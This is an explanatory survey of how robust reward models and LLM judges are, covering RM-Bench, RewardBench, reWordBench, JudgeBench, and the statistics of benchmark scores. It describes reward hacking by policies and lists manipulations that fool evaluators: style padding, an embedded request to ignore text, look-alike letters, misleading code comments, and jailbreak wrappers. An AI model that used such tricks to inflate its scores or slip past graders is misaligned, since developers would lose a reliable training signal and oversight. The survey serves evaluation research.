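# Robustness of LLM judges and reward models to adversarial and near-identical responses

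## Reward models, LLM judges and the two parts of robustness

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that should be higher for better responses. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to rate one response or pick the better of two, often with a written explanation. Both types of evaluator replace human graders, who are slow and expensive. Developers use evaluators to compare finished models and to train new ones, so an evaluator's blind spots can carry over to the models it helps train. A robust evaluator keeps the same verdict when only the wording of a response changes, and revises it when the substance changes.

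### What evaluators are for

LLM judges are most visibly used to rank models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected chat assistants' answers to 80 multi-turn questions and asked GPT-4 which were better. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched each other. This result did much to get LLM judges accepted as an evaluation method.

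Evaluators also choose among answers from a single model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, an evaluator scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers filter training data in a similar way (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

The most demanding job is supplying the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the pipeline in two steps. Developers first train a reward model on human preferences, as a proxy for a "ground truth" reward that nobody can observe directly. They then adjust the policy, which is the language model in training, to maximise

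average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy writes, and r(x, y) its score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the model it started as, and λ sets the price of drifting.

The same evaluator error does different amounts of harm in these settings. When an evaluator ranks models, its errors partly cancel, provided they don't favour one model's style. Errors do more harm in best-of-n, because choosing the highest-scoring answer out of many favours overrated answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores, so answers that the evaluator overrates become more frequent with every update.

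### Scalar reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. In the standard design described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the network takes the prompt and response together as input, and a small linear layer converts its internal representation of the final token into a single score. A variant, the process reward model, scores each step of a worked solution instead of the whole.

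The training data are preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, where the choice comes from people or from another model. To get from choices to scores, developers borrow a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item i a hidden strength p_i > 0 and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), turns that probability into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

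loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of zero, the model gives the two responses even odds and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

Two features of the formula matter for robustness. First, the loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 4.48 means little unless it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. Second, the loss contains no term for truth, so a reward model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses in the data. If annotators happened to choose longer answers, scoring longer answers higher will lower the loss whether or not length made them better. A surface feature that predicts the label without causing quality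 is a shortcut. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) add in *reWordBench* that reward models are especially exposed to shortcuts because human judgments are expensive, which keeps the training sets small.

### Judges that compare and judges that check

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, not a special output layer. Zheng and colleagues distinguished pairwise comparison, single-answer grading and reference-guided grading, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same formats. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds yes/no questions and multiple choice.

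A pairwise judge compares two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, which gets expensive, and the order of the answers can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Their conservative remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer won both times. Single-answer grading avoids both problems, but it can miss subtle differences that a side-by-side comparison would reveal.

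A reference-guided judge also receives a known good answer and checks the response against it. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when it had a reference solution. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain these errors, because GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misjudged when given that problem alone. The wrong solutions it was shown misled it. The rates come from a 2023 model and only 20 trials per prompt, so they are of historical interest, but a reference is still the obvious thing to supply when one exists, which isn't the case for most open-ended requests.

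Whether a reward model or an LLM judge is better depends on the material being judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that LLM judges tend to trail reward models on benchmarks made for reward models. Malik and colleagues found a closer contest than that suggests. Their best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% against 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, but Gemini led on maths by 89.8% to 77.6%.

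### Ranking accuracy

Those percentages are ranking accuracies, the standard measure of an evaluator: the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs, and a result well below that means that something in the wrong answers is raising their scores. Malik and colleagues set one good response against three bad ones, which lowers chance to 25%, so 60% on their benchmark is further above chance than 60% on pairs.

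Accuracy also doesn't measure the margin between scores. A pair in the right order counts the same whether the scores differ by 3 or by 0.001. Razin and colleagues proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write, the policy improves extremely slowly, even when every pair is in the right order. In their analysis, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy less effectively than a much less accurate one whose scores are further apart.

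### Invariance and sensitivity

A robust evaluator needs both invariance and sensitivity. Its ranking should stay the same when wording or format changes but quality does not (invariance), and its score should change when a small edit changes quality (sensitivity).

Wu and colleagues define invariance in two forms. In the strict form, a prompt and response should get about the same score before and after a rewrite that preserves their meaning. But exact equivalence is hard to produce. For example, putting an answer in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score would be fair. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly use a weaker form, in which making the same change to both responses in a pair should not reverse the order of their scores.

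*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) presents an early test of sensitivity that varies the instruction instead of the response. It takes two instructions with similar wording but different meanings and checks whether a good response to one scores higher under that instruction than under the other. Standard training does not include this comparison because it ranks responses to a fixed prompt.

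Meeting one demand does not guarantee meeting the other. An evaluator that gives every response a 7 is perfectly invariant but useless. The *JudgeSense* benchmark (2026) gives a judge the same items under two wordings of the judging instruction and measures how often the verdicts agree. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict both times on every item scores a perfect 1.0. The benchmark intentionally measures stability separately from correctness, so anyone who reads a stability score as a quality score will be misled.

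Real evaluators fail in this direction too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models for mathematics. Both showed excellent invariance to style, since rephrasing a solution or changing its verbosity moved the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. When the researchers kept the solution but replaced the question with an unrelated one, the Skywork model's reward typically fell by about 0.8, while the Qwen model's barely moved and so stayed high for solutions to a different problem. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen penalized many of the solutions heavily but many others little or not at all, and Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

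The opposite failure is an evaluator that notices real changes but also reacts to irrelevant ones. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) ran both kinds of test on four LLM judges. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the judges' average was lower for layout changes, such as extra blank lines or spaces, than for any other test, including rewrites that reversed the correct verdict. With ten items per test, this result is only suggestive. The results on agent transcripts instead show a gap in sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 15 of 16 transcripts correctly when edits had brought them into line with the rubric, but only 11 of 16 when edits had introduced a violation.

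Robustness and sensitivity concern different edits, so their definitions don't imply a trade-off between them. A careful human expert achieves both most of the time. Gu and colleagues do describe the two as a trade-off, and that may hold for particular methods.

### One word about Schrödinger's cat

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of subtle errors and style changes, includes an example that shows both failures in one reward model. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct response is a single sentence that presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a public reward model, scores it 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, at least by the benchmark's label, but lowers the score only to 4.47.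 Adding a closing remark on how paradoxical quantum mechanics is to the wrong sentence raises the score to 4.66.

| Comparison | What differs | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus short wrong version | One word, which decides whether the answer is right | +0.01 |
| Longer wrong minus short wrong version | A closing remark; the error is the same | +0.19 |
| Correct minus longer wrong version | Both | −0.18 |

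The padding changed the score nineteen times as much as the error did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the margins give the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of beating the version with one corrupted word and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer version.

Ranking accuracy counts the one-word pair as a success, even though the margin is only a hundredth. Best-of-n over these three responses would return the longer wrong one. Reinforcement learning could do worse, because many methods compare each response with the average score for the prompt. Here that average is about 4.54 if the three responses are equally common. The correct response scores below it, so an update on these scores would make the correct response rarer.

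This is a single example, picked to make a point. Liu and colleagues attribute the 4.66 to length, but the content of the extra remark might also have contributed. When a label depends on a single word, someone has to be sure that word is right. Here a physicist could quibble with the label, since the cat does become entangled with the radioactive atom in the box.

### Where difficult responses come from

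Many of the responses that evaluators misjudge are ordinary model errors, not deliberate attacks. For their maths and code questions, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on each problem and kept one right and one wrong answer, which they identified using known solutions and unit tests. The wrong answers are hard to catch because a capable model writes them as fluently as right ones.

Deliberate manipulation is different because somebody alters a response to raise its score. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. An attacker with access to a reward model's internals can automatically search for text that raises the score. Tiwari and colleagues used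 such a search to raise the average reward of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 on a small Skywork model, but the same method failed against Qwen's reward model.

A policy can arrive at similar text during training without an attacker. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, regardless of why they scored well, so over many updates the policy drifts towards responses that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. Tiwari and colleagues observed policies that earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of their problems. A test set collected before training cannot contain these responses, because the policy that writes them does not exist yet.

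Three terms for difficult responses are easy to confuse. A hard negative is a rejected response that is hard for the evaluator to tell from a good one. A near-identical pair is a preference pair whose responses share almost all their text but differ in one detail that makes one better. An adversarial response is one that a person or an optimisation process generated or altered so that the evaluator scores it above its true quality.

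The short wrong sentence about the cat is a hard negative for URM-LLaMa-3-8B, and it forms a near-identical pair with the correct sentence. It is not adversarial, because nobody chose "entanglement" for its effect on the score. An adversarial response need not resemble a good answer and can be just a string of connectives and formatting marks, provided it raises the score. The two categories overlap when an attacker's text is used as the rejected response in a training pair.

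Hardness also depends on the evaluator, while near-identity depends only on the texts. In one part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and the rejected responses answer the rewritten version. Their best reward model picked the right response 98.4% of the time, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of those responses are hard negatives for Gemini but easy for the reward model, so anyone who collects hard negatives should say which evaluator found them hard.

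## Testing whether a judge notices one small error

A test of an evaluator's sensitivity uses pairs in which one answer is right and the other slightly wrong, and counts how often the right one scores higher. The hard part is making the pairs, because an evaluator can pass without detecting the error if the two answers differ in any other way.

### Why the older pairs were too easy

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has this problem in its chat section. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*) built the benchmark largely from existing datasets, and many of its chat pairs set a strong model against a weak one. In one group of 100 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, wrote the rejected ones. Strong models write longer and better-organised answers, so an evaluator can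 identify the chosen answer from style alone. Of the 20 best open models in 2024, 18 scored above 90% on this section. The maths pairs have a related flaw, because people wrote the correct solutions and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

The code pairs are the exception, because style doesn't reveal which program is correct. Each pair consists of a correct program and a buggy version of it, and the pairs cover 164 problems in each of six programming languages. The two versions often differ by only one or two tokens (words or pieces of words). Even so, the best reward model of the time, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 97.3% on the combined maths and code section. Maths and code count equally towards that score, so the model must have ranked at least 94.6% of the code pairs correctly.

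So near-identical text does not by itself make a pair hard. RM-Bench takes its coding problems from the same collection but pairs a correct program with an incorrect one, both written by GPT-4o. ArmoRM scores only 53.1% on these pairs, according to a table in Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), *RIGHTDIFF*. A likely reason is that a bug in an otherwise correct program looks out of place, whereas a program that GPT-4o got wrong by itself is coherent throughout. A reward model also scores each program alone, so it can't compare the two to find the difference.

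### How RM-Bench is built

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench so that a judge couldn't pick the right answer by recognizing which one a stronger model wrote. GPT-4o writes both answers in every pair except those about harmful requests, which make up about a fifth of the set. The method for obtaining a wrong answer depends on the subject.

For chat, they had GPT-4o answer 519 factual questions, then prompted it with 23 worked examples of corrupted sentences to insert a factual error into each of its answers. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the inserted error was actually false, and dropped the question if either check failed. Only 183 questions remained, a loss of almost two thirds.

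The maths and code examples use GPT-4o's own right and wrong answers from repeated attempts at each problem, with no errors inserted. This left 228 of the 984 coding problems, because GPT-4o had to solve a problem at least once and fail it at least once.

In each safety pair, one answer refuses the request and the other complies, so the error is not a small one. Refusing is right when the request is harmful and wrong when it only sounds harmful. The harmful answers also come from a different, uncensored model.

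The next step is to vary the style. GPT-4o's default answers are detailed and use Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to get a plain detailed version, then summarise that to get a concise one. Each prompt now has three right and three wrong answers, which gives nine pairings:

| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
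|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the three pairings in which the right answer is more elaborate, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. The answers differ greatly in length in chat, where concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed wrong ones average 406. They differ much less in code, where lengths range from about 490 to 660 tokens.

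Restyling can change an answer's content as well as its style. One coding task asks for rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero. The wrong program calls Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. In the detailed version, GPT-4o added a false claim, absent from the concise version, that this function rounds halves away from zero. The normal pairs also aren't all near-identical. The concise answers about Schrödinger's cat differ in one word, but the detailed ones differ in wording throughout. Normal accuracy therefore measures whether an evaluator finds an error in an answer that looks about as good as the right one, which is a looser test than finding a one-word edit.

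### What a score below 50% means

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score in the results Liu and colleagues published in 2024, with 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. These scores are now dated, but the drop from easy to hard pairs is still the clearest illustration of what the benchmark detects.

An evaluator that guessed would score 50% on easy, normal and hard pairs. One that judged only correctness would also score the same on all three, though not necessarily 50%, because the errors are the same. One that judged only style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong. So accuracy below 50% on hard pairs means that the evaluator usually follows style when style and correctness conflict.

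The 46.6% average understates the problem because safety is far easier than the other three subjects. On hard pairs, the same model scored about 93% in safety but 33.9% in chat, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in maths, and its average without safety is 31%.

The maths scores allow a rough estimate of how much correctness and style each matter. If each adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the right answer wins, as differences in score do in the Bradley-Terry model, then accuracies of 87.6% on easy pairs and 28.4% on hard ones imply a contribution of about 0.5 from correctness and 1.4 from style. These values predict 63% accuracy on normal pairs, close to the actual 65.9%. On this estimate, the more elaborate style affected the log-odds almost three times as much as correctness did.

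A reward model can have high hard accuracy without being robust. The highest hard accuracy in the 2024 results, 69.6%, belongs to a model from the Tülu family that scored only 53.6% on easy pairs. It favors plain answers, which helps on hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and hurts on easy pairs, where the right answer is. Better signs of robustness are high normal accuracy and a small gap between easy and hard accuracy, whichever is higher.

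### Whether better scores lead to better policies

A benchmark is useful for training only if reward models that score well on it also produce good policies. Liu and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench with how well policies performed after training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They found a correlation of r = 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with r = 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

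This is weak evidence. The comparison used four reward models, all from one family, and three types of task. The reported p-values are consistent with twelve data points, and points that share a reward model aren't independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the first correlation would run from about zero to 0.85, with the RewardBench figure well inside it. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. Their reason is that code answers tend to share a style anyway, but with so few points this choice can change the result.

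For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the picks. The relationship mostly disappeared when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Low scorers produced worse policies, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% did about equally well. Some of the top scorers produced poor policies because they were built on a different base model than the policy was. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the top scorer.

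RewardBench is a worse predictor of performance after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that the top models' RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the performance of the resulting policies. So benchmark scores are a fair guide to choosing an evaluator for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they can be used to rule out bad evaluators but not to choose among decent ones.

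### Tests for prompted judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether an LLM judge notices that an answer addresses the wrong request. To build most of its adversarial pairs, the researchers took an instruction with a good answer, found or wrote a similar instruction that asks for something else, and used an answer to the second instruction as the rejected response. In the largest adversarial group, a weaker model wrote the right answer and a stronger model wrote the wrong one. This reverses the clue that gave away the right answer in the older chat pairs, so a judge that relies on polish is led to the wrong one.

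Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial set. GPT-4 did best but fell well short of human experts, and better prompting improved its score by 10%. Reward models failed in the same way. Lambert and colleagues included LLMBar in RewardBench's harder chat section, where Starling-RM-34B got 91% of the natural pairs right but only 31% of that largest adversarial group. Malik and colleagues later used the same method to produce the off-topic answers in RewardBench 2. Good reward models now nearly always catch these answers.

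Errors of reasoning and fact are harder for judges to detect. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) converts difficult exam-style datasets on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding into pairs of responses, one of them objectively correct. It has 350 pairs from GPT-4-class models and 270 from Claude-3-class models (*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, 2026). Judges see each pair in both orders. GPT-4o scored just above chance in 2024, and reward models scored 59–64%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

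Models that reason at length before answering changed this picture within a year. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, give these accuracies, in per cent:

| Evaluator | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

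Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini improved its score by 20 points on reasoning but by less than 5 on knowledge. That makes sense because a judge with more time can recompute a sum or trace a program, but more thinking can't supply a fact it never learned. The reward model, which writes no reasoning, was ahead on knowledge and behind on reasoning and coding. For checking facts, money may be better spent on a search tool or a reference answer than on a slower judge.

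### Where the scores stand in 2026

The 2024 results on RM-Bench no longer describe the best reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of small reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, and its developers report these RM-Bench accuracies for it and an older, larger model:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
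| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with extra training pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Style barely affects the last model on this test. The developers had first discarded its additional pairs, then reused them with the labels reversed.

RewardBench 2 leaves more room. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, and three of its six parts test for small errors. In the factuality part, some answers come from models told to slip in subtle mistakes, and two LLM judges had to agree on which answers were accurate. The precise-instructions part adds constraints such as avoiding the letter "u", so a single letter can make an answer wrong, and a program checks compliance. For maths, the researchers verified every item by hand. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

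| Evaluator | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, extra pairs | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

These percentages look worse than those on RM-Bench partly because the right answer has to beat three wrong ones. An evaluator that fails an item has lost one to three of these comparisons, so a score of 77.6% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 77.6% and 92.5%.

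The two LLM judges date from 2025, and far stronger models are now in use, so the table probably understates what a frontier judge can do today. Anyone planning to use one should rerun the test with the exact model and prompt, because the prompt and scoring procedure can change the results a great deal. Liu, Zeng and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 74.5% on RM-Bench, while Chen and colleagues list a version of it at 61.0%. Their scores for GPT-4o differ by less than a point.

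In *Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026), Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues still put the top scores at 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. They argue that reward modelling isn't solved despite these scores, because nearly all these tests assume that one answer is better. They asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. An earlier Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave a player who had won nothing that year.

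Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two things. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than some tolerance, and specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%. An evaluator that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has perfect ordinary accuracy but can still have poor specificity. In RewardBench 2, only the part containing questions with many right answers touches on specificity. A test set for small errors should include some pairs whose difference doesn't matter, because otherwise an evaluator that reacts to every difference will do well on it.

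### Whether high scores reflect similar training data

There are good reasons to suspect that RewardBench scores overstate progress. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of its top 20 models either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Improvements from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench did not reliably come with higher scores on seven newer benchmarks. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models without tuning them to either version of the benchmark. The two versions' scores agreed more closely for those models than for other developers' models, which Malik and colleagues take as a possible sign that other developers had fitted their models to the first version.

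The same could be true of Skywork-Reward-V2 on RM-Bench, since RM-Bench takes its prompts from public datasets and the Skywork developers gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Even if the model never saw the test pairs, exposure to the same prompts, or to many errors that GPT-4o made, could teach it what this benchmark's wrong answers tend to look like.

Other results suggest that contamination doesn't explain all of the improvement. The Skywork model also led on RewardBench 2, which was new at the time and consists mostly of previously unreleased prompts. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave a hard accuracy of 86.5% with a Llama base model but 70.1% with a Qwen one of the same size. Copied test items would probably have raised both scores, although base models differ in how readily they memorise. The improvement is probably real, but its size on RM-Bench is uncertain.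 RewardBench 2 has now been public for more than a year, so newer models may have trained on its prompts.

If the developer has released the training data, an auditor can check more directly by searching it for the test prompts and answers. Otherwise the best check is a private set of new pairs from the domain where the judge will be used. Wrong labels in a public test can also help, because a good judge should disagree with them. If experts find pairs in which the answer labelled wrong is actually right, a judge that agrees with most of those labels has probably learned them or makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

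### How far chance can move a score

Private test sets tend to be small, and so are the subject categories within public ones. If an evaluator's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs, the measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 75% accuracy on 129 pairs, the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67.5% to 82.5%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 pairs.

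The figure of 129 chat items comes from RM-Bench's table of statistics, but the paper's text gives 183. The published chat accuracies are all multiples of 1/549, which fits 183 prompts with three style pairings each. The margin for 183 prompts is 6.3 points. The 549 comparisons are not independent, because the three pairings for a prompt contain the same error, and an evaluator that misses it in one style will often miss it in the others. It is therefore safer to compute the interval by resampling whole prompts, with all their versions.

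Many published differences are smaller than these margins. The precise-instructions part of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts, so its scores have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the lead of 66.3% over 61.9% in the table above could be due to chance. The coding scores on *JudgeBench* are consistent with a set of only 42 pairs, so even o3-mini's perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 92%.

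Testing two judges on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on 20 of 129 pairs and the first is right on 13 of those, it leads by 4.7 percentage points, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Twenty disagreements are too few to show which judge is better, so the test needs more pairs of the kind on which they disagree.

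If 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, no matter how many pairs the test has. The best reported average on RM-Bench is now 96.0%, so checking the disputed labels may be more useful than adding new pairs.

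## Keeping scores stable when only the wording changes

An evaluator can be good at finding errors and still score an answer differently when it is reworded. Researchers can test for this by taking pairs whose correct ranking is known, changing the wording or format without changing which response is better, and measuring how far ranking accuracy drops. If accuracy drops from 90% to 75%, at least 15 of every 100 pairs were ranked correctly before the change but not after it.

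Wu and colleagues built reWordBench this way from the pairs in RewardBench. They designed its 28 transformations by hand without tuning them to any model. They expect attacks aimed at a particular model to do more damage.

### The 28 transformations

Nine controlled transformations put the original text into a fixed template so that its meaning can't change. Ten natural transformations imitate noise found in real use, such as typos, paraphrases and speech-recognition errors. The other nine target code, maths or safety. Four of these put a known jailbreak prompt (one written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules) around a harmful request to test whether the evaluator starts to prefer the harmful answer to a refusal.

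Wu and colleagues tested seven reward models and three LLM judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table gives accuracies in per cent, before and after the change, for the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and the LLM judge Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B:

| Group | Change | Reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Ten quotation marks on each side of prompt and response | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
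| Controlled | The chosen response quoted before the prompt, with a request to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 95 → 81 |
| Controlled | Prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher, with an explanation | 91 → 66 | 95 → 86 |
| Natural | Neighbouring letters swapped in half the words | 91 → 84 | 92 → 88 |
| Natural | Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Natural | Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
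| Targeted | Python code compacted and its variables renamed | 93 → 91 | 99 → 96 |
| Targeted | Answer formats swapped in maths | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Targeted | Comments that call the good code bad and the bad code good | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
| Targeted | The other response's code appended after the end of the program | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |

These models are old, so the table is more useful for showing which changes do damage than for predicting how a current evaluator would score. Paraphrasing hurts more than typos. Replacing letters with look-alikes reduces both models to little better than guessing, although a human reader would see no difference.

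Not every row tests only invariance. An evaluator that can't read the cipher lacks a skill, which is a different problem from being misled by wording. The appended code tests sensitivity, because both responses contain the same two pieces of code in opposite order and only the first piece runs. The reward model's 15% accuracy suggests that it mostly judged by the last piece. The comments lower accuracy because their labels are false. When Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to both responses, the reward model's accuracy stayed at 93%.

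The ten models also had different weaknesses. After 18 of the 28 transformations, the reward model that had been the most accurate beforehand no longer was. Two of the jailbreak prompts changed the Skywork reward model's accuracy by no more than four points but cut the accuracy of another LLM judge, Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B, from 91% to about 10%.

### Swapping the answer format in maths

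In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct solution happens to give its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong solution gives it under a heading, so a reward model can pick the right solution from the format. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Across the models they tested, the scores of correct solutions fell and those of wrong solutions rose, as one would expect if the boxed format raised scores.

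The Skywork model still ranked most pairs correctly, so it wasn't relying on format alone. If correctness and format each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in the earlier estimate for RM-Bench, then correctness contributes about 2.0 and format about 1.0. With the same format on both sides, the model would score about 88%, so roughly seven points of its original accuracy came from the format. Not every model had learned this shortcut, as the accuracy of internlm2-20b-reward went from 94% to 95% after the swap.

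### Why the test compares rankings

Wu and colleagues look mainly at rankings because a change such as added quotation marks may justify a slightly lower score, but should lower both responses' scores by about the same amount. Rankings also allow comparisons between models that score on different scales. For the answers to the Wimbledon question, one Skywork model's scores span more than 20 points, while ArmoRM's span about 0.05.

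But a ranking test can make an evaluator look more stable than it is. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the raw scores a lot but hardly affected accuracy, and they warn that this could destabilise reinforcement learning. Changing both responses in the same way is also an easier test than real use, where one answer may be plain and another full of headings. RM-Bench's mixed-style pairs cover that case.

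### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Nobody can list every way in which an input might vary, so Wu and colleagues trained on only one, the paraphrase, and checked whether the benefit carried over to the others. They started from HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations in which people rated each response, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase the responses. Paraphrasing the prompts as well worked less well in early trials. Because the data are ratings and not pairs, the standard loss is the squared error between the model's score and the human one. The new loss adds a second term:

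loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

Here s is the human rating of response y, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises a difference between their scores. Wu and colleagues used α = 10.

A simpler option is to add the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings as the originals:

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + ( r(x, y′) − s )²

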